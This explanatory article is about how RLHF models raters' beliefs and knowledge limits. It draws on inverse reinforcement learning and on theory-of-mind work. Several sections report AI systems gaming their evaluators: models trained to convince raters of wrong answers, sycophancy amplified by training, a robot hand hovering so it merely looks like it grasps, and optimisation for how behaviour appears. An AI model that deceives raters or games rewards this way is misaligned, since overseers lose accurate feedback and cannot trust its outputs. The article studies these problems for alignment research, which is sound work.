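# Modelling what raters know and believe when training language models on human feedback

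## How feedback training works and what it assumes about the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. The method is appealing because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The person who picks is called the rater, or in some papers the evaluator, labeler or annotator. Sometimes another language model does the rating instead.

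The standard method treats each choice a rater makes between two answers as evidence of which is better, which is reasonable as long as the rater can tell. A rater who cannot follow the proof, has not read the source or believes a false claim will still choose one, and the model will be trained on that choice. Since 2023, researchers have proposed various ways to deal with this problem. Some add a belief model, which explicitly represents what the rater believes to be true. Others try to supply the missing knowledge before the rater's judgement is used in training.

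### From a comparison to a trained model

The method in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. With language models, raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead, but the steps are the same. Developers collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any output a single score, to predict the raters' choices. Then, in a step called policy optimisation, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. They add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

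Fitting the reward model takes a theory of how picks depend on value. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage over the alternative. For a pair it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(beta × (value of A − value of B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 50%, and a large positive number gives nearly 100%. For pairs, this model of the rater is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Beta is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the rater's choices follow differences in value. When beta is zero, the rater chooses at random, and when it is very high, the rater almost always picks the better option.

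Most implementations leave beta at 1 without comment. Comparisons alone cannot reveal it, because doubling every value and halving beta leaves the predicted picks unchanged. Estimating beta therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning some options whose value the developer already knows, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting beta too high is particularly damaging to the inferred values. A deeper problem is that a single fixed beta treats every departure from the rater's true preference as uniform random noise, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

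*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO calculates an output's reward from how much more probable the output is under the trained model than under the starting model. It puts this reward into the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it still treats a rater's pick as a noisy measurement of value. "Feedback training" here covers both DPO and training with a separate reward model.

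### A confident answer that happens to be false

The formula does not specify whose estimate of the value it uses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wrote the general version with expected reward, so a person choosing between options with uncertain results weighs each result by its probability. For plain comparisons, though, they treated each option as exactly the behaviour shown, with no uncertainty. That assumption suits a clip of a robot better than a factual claim, whose value depends on whether it is true.

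Suppose a model gives two answers to a factual question. One is confident and specific, worth +2 if true and −2 if false. The other is hedged and correct, but so vague that it is worth only 0.2. The rater cannot check but is 90% sure that the confident answer is true, and so expects it to be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. With beta at 1, the rater prefers the confident answer with probability sigmoid(1.6 − 0.2), about 80%. But the confident answer is false, and a rater who knew this would compare −2 with 0.2 and prefer it only about 10% of the time.

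Standard training infers from the 80% that the confident answer is better by 1.4, when it is really worse by 2.2. Adjusting beta does not help, since under any positive beta the worse option is chosen less than half the time. Treating the rater as less reliable therefore changes the size of the learned gap but not its direction.

Because of this error, policy optimisation then makes the false answer more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the exact solution of the penalised training problem, in which the trained model's probability for an output is its starting probability times e^(pressure × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. "Pressure" is how hard the training pushes against the penalty. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the false answer's probability rises from 50% to 80% at pressure 1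 and to more than 98% at pressure 3. With the informed rater's reward values, it would fall to 10% at pressure 1.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that even weak optimisation for reward increases it whenever the starting model's answers that agree with the user tend to earn higher reward, and they trace that link to raters who favour agreement. The effect shrinks when the starting model already puts so much probability on the correct answer that it almost never agrees with the false belief.

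A learner that knows the rater's belief can do better. It treats the 80% as evidence of the advantage the rater expects from the confident answer, so 0.9 times the answer's advantage if true plus 0.1 times its advantage if false equals 1.4. This equation has two unknowns, so the learner also needs picks from a rater with a different belief. A rater who is 50% sure expects the confident answer to be slightly worse and picks it about 45% of the time, which gives a second equation with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a total of −0.2. Solving the two equations gives the correct advantages, 1.8 if the answer is true and −2.2 if it is false.

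The arithmetic is easy because the learner in the example already knows the figures of 90% and 50%, which are hard to obtain. Even with those figures, it would have to find out whether a new answer is true before scoring it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, an older field that infers what people want from how they act, had already tried this kind of correction on people who act on false beliefs. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the RLHF literature seldom mentions that field.

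### Four ways for a judgement to go wrong

A random slip is a misreading or a wrong click. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the difference between the clips.

A bias shifts a rater's choices consistently in one direction for reasons unrelated to what the rater is supposed to judge. For example, a rater is biased if they know a confident answer is false but still give it credit for sounding assured.

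A knowledge limit is something relevant that the rater cannot see, check or understand. An argument may be too hard to follow, a source may be unavailable, or the rater may see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses the last case.

A false belief is a definite mistake about the facts. It often results from a knowledge limit, but the two affect the data differently. The rater who is 50% sure that the confident answer is true has a knowledge limit but no false belief, and leans slightly towards the hedged answer. The rater who is 90% sure has mistaken the confident answer for a true one. This mistake can be reasonable, since 90% is the right degree of confidence if nine in ten answers of that sort are true.

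More raters help only with slips. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the condition for averaging to work. Errors fade as labels accumulate if they are independent from one rater to the next and centred on the preference the developer wants to learn. A shift in a common direction survives any number of labels, even when the raters never influence one another. (Their own concern is the effect of stress on raters, for which they offer a hypothesis and no rater data, but the point about averages is general.)

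Slips come close to meeting the condition. They are scattered, so averaging leaves only a mild pull towards 50%, which the formula can allow for and which does not reverse the order of two answers. The other errors would cancel only if raters happened to err in opposite directions, and there is little reason to expect that when they all lack the same source or share the same misconception. In the example, a single rater prefers the false answer 80% of the time, and a majority of eleven such raters prefers it about 99% of the time.

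Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of these limits in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They list careless mistakes (among which they count cognitive biases), partial observation, tasks too hard to judge, and raters whom the model misleads, and they note that mistakes can be correlated across raters. For hard tasks, they cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit. For partial observation, they cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover in the rater's line of sight, because hovering there looked like grasping on a flat screen.

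Casper and colleagues consider carelessness and partial observation tractable problems, but hard tasks and misled raters fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. Part of their reason, which bears directly on belief models, is that it is very difficult to model how people misjudge systems more capable than themselves.

### What happens with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to observe the problem directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models of about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

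For the stories, 35 freelancers each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. In the story task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chat preferences. In the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

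| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, their judgments became less accurate than a coin toss. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness does not explain the result. In the story task, more raters were completely certain of wrong answers, which looks much more like false belief than noise.

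Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to ordinary feedback training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the story task were never given the story. The language model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that average about 5,000, and by GPT-4o's estimate this left out information it needed to answer in more than 86% of cases. Training can hardly teach a model to answer correctly without that information, so it may teach the model to be persuasive instead.

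Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose above 70%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So part of the original result seems to have depended on the particular model or prompt.

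Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the story out deliberately, to represent a person with no time to check a long text. On that reading, the experiment still shows that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can produce answers that fool people who can only partly check them. It is weak evidence about how often standard training does this when the judge is better informed.

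Later studies looked more closely at the raters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Before rating, these people scored the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Yet their ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures of factuality and the other qualities in the survey.

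Raters probably do care about the truth. When Chen and colleagues measured a quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer, people's stated priorities did match their ratings. Raters seem to reward answers they perceive as factual, and surface features may contribute to that perception. This remains an interpretation, because the data are correlational and the text measures are crude.

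Asking raters about their beliefs may not reveal what led to their choices, because their explanations can be unreliable. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for details found only in it. The swap came after the choice, so the study does not show that the choices themselves were wrong.

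Wu also deliberately corrupted labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest margins flipped 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences, nearly as many as the 44% flipped by reversing half of all comparisons at random. Reversing the 30% with the widest margins flipped only 23%. If missing knowledge mostly changes raters' judgments in close comparisons, which seems plausible, a modest amount of it could do considerable damage. Developers might not notice, because the usual check is the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were reversed at random.

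*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging, the other half of the running example, with 210 people in a puzzle task where an AI partner sent messages about its moves. When the partner hedged on the moves that were wrong, people rated its moves as less correct overall and accepted 74% of its correct moves, compared with 79% when the messages were generic. They also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. A rating of apparent correctness would therefore have counted against the messages that helped people most. The benefit depended on where the partner hedged. When it hedged according to its own uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its errors, people accepted only 60% of its correct moves and did not show the same improvement in telling right from wrong.

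## Earlier models of mistaken demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward that would explain the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, and most later methods apply the Boltzmann choice model to the demonstrator's actions.

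Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods normally assume that the demonstrator has correct beliefs about the world. If a driver takes a long detour because she wrongly thinks a bridge is closed, standard IRL can attribute the detour only to a preference for the longer road or to a random error. To account for her false belief, the method has to infer both her beliefs and her preferences from the same behaviour.

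### A walk to a closed café

Suppose someone walks to café A, which is closed, and an observer wants to know whether they prefer A or café B. The observer starts with even odds on the two preferences. A person who prefers A and thinks it is open walks there with probability 0.9. Anyone who prefers B, or who knows that A is closed, walks there with probability 0.1.

If the observer assumes the walker knew A was closed, the walk has probability 0.1 under either preference, so the odds stay even. Standard IRL makes this assumption, because it takes the demonstrator's beliefs to be true.

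Now suppose there is an even chance that the walker thought A was open. The probability of the walk is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for someone who prefers A, and still 0.1 for someone who prefers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the walker prefers A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

The walk is also evidence about what the walker believed. The probability that the walker prefers A and thought it was open is now 75%, and the other three combinations of preference and belief have about 8% each. So the probability that the walker thought A was open has risen from 50% to 83%.

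The inferred preference depends on what the observer assumed beforehand about the walker's belief. If the observer assumed a 10% chance that the walker thought A was open, the probability that the walker prefers A is 64%. If the observer assumed a 90% chance, it is 89%. The observer cannot tell from one walk which assumption was right.

### Inferring beliefs and desires from a path

Psychologists worked out this kind of inference in order to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer works backwards through another person's planning, and favours the goals that would have produced the actions. Early models of this type gave the person full knowledge of the world. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, removed that assumption. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists'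 term for the ability to explain actions by beliefs and desires.)

Their test case is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and turns back to eat Korean food. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner, even though that truck never appears.

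The model takes the map and the student's path as its inputs. It represents his belief as a probability for each arrangement of trucks, and updates that belief whenever he sees something new:

new belief in an arrangement ∝ P(what he sees | the arrangement) × old belief in it

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to one. Each step costs the student one point, and eating at a truck earns a reward that depends on how much he likes it. He plans to maximise his expected total given his beliefs, with some Boltzmann noise. The model tries many combinations of starting belief and reward, calculates how probable the path is under each, and weights the combinations accordingly. Going round the building makes sense only if he hoped for something better than Korean food. Because he then turned back, he can't have been hoping for the Lebanese truck.

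Baker and colleagues showed animations of such paths to 16 people, who rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot. Across the 54 completed paths, the model's estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student had full knowledge, and 0.61 and 0.39 for one in which he could start with a false belief but never update it.

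*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to 73 scenarios and added a second experiment, in which participants knew which food carts the person preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work out the locations from the person's search. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements.

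| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first two rows strongly support inferring beliefs and desires together, because leaving out false beliefs makes the estimates of desires worse too. The last row is a reason for some caution, because a formula based only on which way the person moved, with weights fitted to the ratings, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model.

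These correlations measure the model's agreement with human observers. The experiments show that people routinely make this inference, and in a fairly orderly way. They cannot show that either the model or the observers would be right about a real person, because the student is an animated shape with no real preferences.

Some later work simplifies Baker's joint formula for goals and beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar formula but assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, which leaves only the goal and the state to infer.

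### Ignorance mixed with temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, brought the approach to machine learning, where the aim is to find out what people value. The person in their model can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and k sets how impatient the person is. A "naive" person does not foresee that a nearby treat will become tempting, while a "sophisticated" person does and takes another route.

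The inputs are one or more paths through a small grid of restaurants. The unknowns are the value of each restaurant, the starting belief, k, the amount of noise in the choices, and whether the person discounts at all and, if so, naively or not. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, and calculated the posterior by going through a grid of possible values:

P(person's properties | path) ∝ P(path | properties) × P(properties)

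In one example, a person takes a longer route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. The person may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. If the model assumes the person strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the path is evidence that they like noodles. If it assumes they knew the shop was closed, the path carries no information about whether they like noodles, as with the walk to café A.

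Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same paths. The 120 participants who knew that the person had accurate beliefs gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 participants, who did not know this, wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's top three explanations matched theirs.

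The last experiment tested whether the model could infer a preference that went against the person's most frequent choice. Fifty participants saw a person end up at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. The model put the probability that the person really preferred the café at 0.59, while a model without the temptation effect favoured the doughnut shop. Of the participants, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the reported margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than other people's guesses.

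### Fitting what demonstrators think their actions do

The student and the restaurant-goer are wrong about the state of the world, such as which truck is parked where. People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered in a way that would have been sensible on a dry one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this second kind of mistake in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They distinguished the real dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to later states, from the demonstrator's internal dynamics model, what the demonstrator believes those rules to be.

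In their model, the chance of an action in a given state is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's expected value:

Q(state, action) = average over expected next states of [reward + γ × value of the next state]

Here γ discounts the future, and the average is over the next states the demonstrator expects. Standard IRL puts the real dynamics into this equation and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues began with tasks whose reward they already knew, such as reaching a marked target, and solved for the dynamics the demonstrator assumed. They could then use the fitted internal model on tasks with unknown rewards.

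Knowing the reward is not quite enough to identify the demonstrator's internal model. If every demonstration aims at the same target, the demonstrator could simply believe that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used many tasks with different targets, and in some experiments they also restricted the internal model to outcomes that are possible under the real dynamics.

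They first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 cells who had the arrow keys mixed up. The fitted internal models became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and they were much easier to learn when the mix-up was the same in every cell. Standard IRL failed to recover these users' rewards, but the same algorithm recovered them accurately once it had the fitted internal model. An adapted version of SERD, an older method that estimates the reward and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach.

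The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds without assistance software and 45 with it. Reddy and colleagues fitted the internal model by comparing different settings of the game's physics, and found that the players' actions made more sense for a slower game than the real one. The software then used this model to work out where a player expected a key press to take the lander, and chose the action that would bring it closest to there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

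This is good evidence that the fitted model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. A player who understood the physics but couldn't react in time might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The game's goal was known, so the study did not test whether the method recovers real people's unknown rewards.

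The method requires the demonstrator's internal model to stay fixed while they act. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement and consider a demonstrator who is still improving. They prove that an observer can infer the reward when the demonstrator learns in certain ways, but that no such guarantee is possible for some other ways of learning.

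### From demonstrations to ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, came closest to feedback training, because in their set-up the robot acts and the person rates it. The rater may be wrong about what the robot can do. Gong and Zhang's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the owner dislikes the way it cleans.

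Their method, GeReL, takes the robot's behaviours and the ratings as inputs. It infers both the rater's reward and the rater's belief about the robot's dynamics. It assumes that the rater first imagines how the robot ought to behave, given that reward and that belief, and then compares the real behaviour with the imagined one:

expected rating = top rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability that the imagined robot would have taken the step the real robot took, and n is the number of steps. Suppose the top rating is 5. If three steps each have a probability of 0.9, the rating is 4.5, but if the third has a probability of 0.1 instead, the rating falls to about 2.2. GeReL searches for the rewards and beliefs that best explain all the ratings together. Because exact calculation is too hard, it uses variational inference, which fits a simpler probability distribution to the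 true posterior.

In simulation, the rater wanted the robot to reach one corner of a grid and avoid another, but was wrong about the robot's controls. The table shows how far each method's inferred rewards were from the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Rater thinks up and down are swapped | Rater thinks all four directions are rotated |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
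| GeReL with the belief fixed at the truth | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard IRL (maximum entropy) | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With the controls swapped, the two methods that assumed the rater's belief was correct learned roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted. However, the simulated ratings followed GeReL's own model of how raters behave, so the test favours GeReL.

Gong and Zhang also recruited people online to rate a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could use an umbrella but might then spill the coffee. One group of 12 valid participants saw a humanoid robot, and another group of 12 saw a wheeled one. Gong and Zhang had set the humanoid to spill less under an umbrella than the wheeled robot, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale) and cared more about it getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL correctly inferred both differences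 from the ratings, while the version with a fixed belief inferred the difference in preference in the wrong direction.

That is encouraging, because the method used real people's ratings and Gong and Zhang could check it against what those people had told them. But the check is coarse, since it covers only the direction of two differences between small groups, and the "false" belief was false only because the experimenters had decided how often each robot would spill.

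*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a later proposal for learning from preferences, cites the papers by Gong and Zhang, Evans et al., and Reddy et al.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these methods rely on assumptions that were not learned from the behaviour. Baker and Evans and their colleagues assumed that people plan sensibly apart from the weaknesses included in the model, Reddy and colleagues used known rewards, and Gong and Zhang fixed a formula for ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot do without such assumptions.

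They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner covers everything else that affects the person's decisions, including false beliefs, biases and limits on thinking ahead. To give the learner every advantage, they assumed it starts with a description of what the person would do in every situation. The learner then has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals that behaviour.

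Every reward belongs to some such pair, because for any reward R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behaviour. More observation cannot help, since the learner already knows all the person's behaviour. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible loss.

In the café example, a contrary person would head for whichever café they like less. A contrary person who prefers B would make exactly the same walks as an ordinary person who prefers A. If the observer thinks contrary and ordinary people are equally likely, the 83% falls back to 50%, and more walks will not change it.

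Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out the hypothesis that people are contrary by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs need only a few more lines of code than that. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person plans perfectly and wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake. A third combines the opposite of that reward with a planner that always chooses the worst action.

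A sensible account of a person probably needs more than that. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with themselves at different times, which suggests that the behaviour does not determine these details. They offer this part as a conjecture. Even if it were wrong, simplicity would still not be enough, because reversing both the planner and the reward of the sensible account gives another that is about equally simple and wants the exact opposite. (The result does require a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.)

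One of their examples involves beliefs directly. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two explanations give Alice opposite goals and opposite beliefs, but both predict that she calls. In practice an observer would learn more from other hands, especially ones where Alice knew Bob's cards, but interpreting those hands also requires assumptions about how people's goals show in their actions.

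Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 feedback-training paper, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" problem also gives the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, which Christiano considers a wide-open problem.

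Christiano argues that a perfect model of a person's behaviour can only reproduce that behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system has to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, so he calls the model of errors "the main affair". Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't identify which actions the person would want to take back. He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that one will do for designing a city or running a company.

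### What can break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so neither argument shows that inferring values is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which favour some combinations of planner and reward over others and cannot be learned from observation alone. An observer might assume, for example, that people who sound disappointed usually are. If the walker groans at the door of café A, that counts against the explanation that the walker is a contrary person who wanted B all along. The assumption could be wrong, since people sometimes groan out of politeness, but a learner needs some assumption of this kind.

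Giving people known tasks is another way to separate the reward from the planner. Reddy and colleagues told players where to land, which fixed the reward, so any oddities in the players' behaviour had to come from the planner. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the researchers knew the reward from the instructions rather than inferring it from behaviour. The method assumes that players really did adopt the goal and that they would carry the same misconceptions into other tasks.

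*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) explores learning the planner from data, but this does not avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of the paper a promising first try. They describe a flexible planner that starts close to noisily rational and then adapts to a biased demonstrator, but that starting point is itself a normative assumption.

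Gong and Zhang reply more directly that the theorem applies only when the learner is free to choose how a person turns rewards and beliefs into judgements. Their method fixes that process and leaves only the reward and the belief unknown, which rules out contrary planners. They admit that several answers may still fit the data, and their simulation suggests why. A rater who approves when the robot presses "down" may want it at the bottom of the grid, or may want it at the top and think that "down" means up. Only finer details, such as how the ratings change with distance from the goal, can distinguish the two. So their reply is correct, but a milder form of the same trade-off between goals and beliefs remains.

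### How much a wrong model costs

Any of these assumptions will be slightly wrong about real people, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that the inferred reward can be wrong by any amount even when the demonstrator's behaviour departs only slightly from the assumed model, if the departures fall in the most harmful places.

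The Boltzmann formula helps show how this can happen. With beta at 1, the demonstrator chooses the better option 99.3% of the time when its advantage is 5, and 99.995% of the time when its advantage is 10. An increase of less than one percentage point in how often the demonstrator chooses the better option therefore doubles the inferred advantage.

Hong and colleagues also found assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. They then simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others who gave too little weight to the future. In these tests, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward. The best predictor of the error was how far a false belief changed the demonstrator's actions, rather than how false the belief was.

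Mistakes can be useful to a learner that models them correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks an option worth 5 over one worth 1, and also over one worth 4, so these choices reveal nothing about the size of the gap. Someone who makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with beta at 1 picks the better option 98% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared several kinds of irrationality and found that, when the learner has the right model of the demonstrator, some make the reward harder to infer and others make it easier.

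Chan and colleagues then had the learner treat every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, whatever its real bias. This harmed reward inference far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too many steps away to notice. The Boltzmann learner assumes the demonstrator saw both, and infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

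## When the rater sees only part of what the system did

A language model that works as an agent runs commands, edits files and reads web pages, while the person who rates its work may see only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The rater in their analysis has to guess at hidden events, like the student who could not see the second food truck, but otherwise behaves as feedback training assumes. They asked what a learner infers from such a rater under standard training, and how much more it could infer given the rater's beliefs.

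Chatbot users often rate answers after seeing only part of what the system did. Someone who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs up or down has usually not seen the web pages the model read to write it. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time of the paper allowed the company to train on that feedback.

### A rater who has to guess what happened

In the model, the system passes through a series of states, which together make up a history. Each history has a return, G, which is the sum of the rewards of its states. The rater sees only a record of the history, such as a log file. After reading it, the rater gives each possible history a probability, written B(history | record), and averages the returns accordingly:

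expected return of a record = sum over histories of B(history | record) × G(history)

The rater then chooses between two records by the usual Boltzmann formula, with expected returns in place of true ones:

P(record 1 preferred to record 2) = sigmoid(beta × (expected return of record 1 − expected return of record 2))

If the record shows everything, B puts all its probability on the true history, and the formula reduces to the standard one. Otherwise B can be any set of probabilities, whether it comes from careful reasoning or a bad guess.

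Standard training assumes that the rater saw the whole history. With unlimited comparisons, the learner knows exactly how often the rater prefers each record, and it can run the sigmoid backwards to turn each frequency into a difference in value. But these are differences between the returns the rater expected. The learner therefore gives each history the return that a rater would guess from its record, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. (It may be off by a constant, which makes no difference to what the system should do.)

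Policy optimisation then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs. This average, J_obs, measures how good the system's behaviour looks, but the rater cares about J, the average true return. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choice formula.

The argument requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the rater, although different states may look alike. If chance affects what the rater sees, the learner observes an average of several choice probabilities. Applying the inverse sigmoid to that average does not give the average difference in value.

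Real people do not follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, but Lang and colleagues regard it as an optimistic assumption because it lets the learner infer precise values from the rater's choices. They also show that training would not always go better if raters chose differently. Suppose the system has three actions, and the second and third normally lead to results that look identical. The third is the best, but it occasionally produces the first action's result instead. If the ratings favour the shared appearance, training picks the second action, which produces that appearance every time. If they favour the first action's result, training picks the first action. At best, the ratings favour neither, and all three actions tie.

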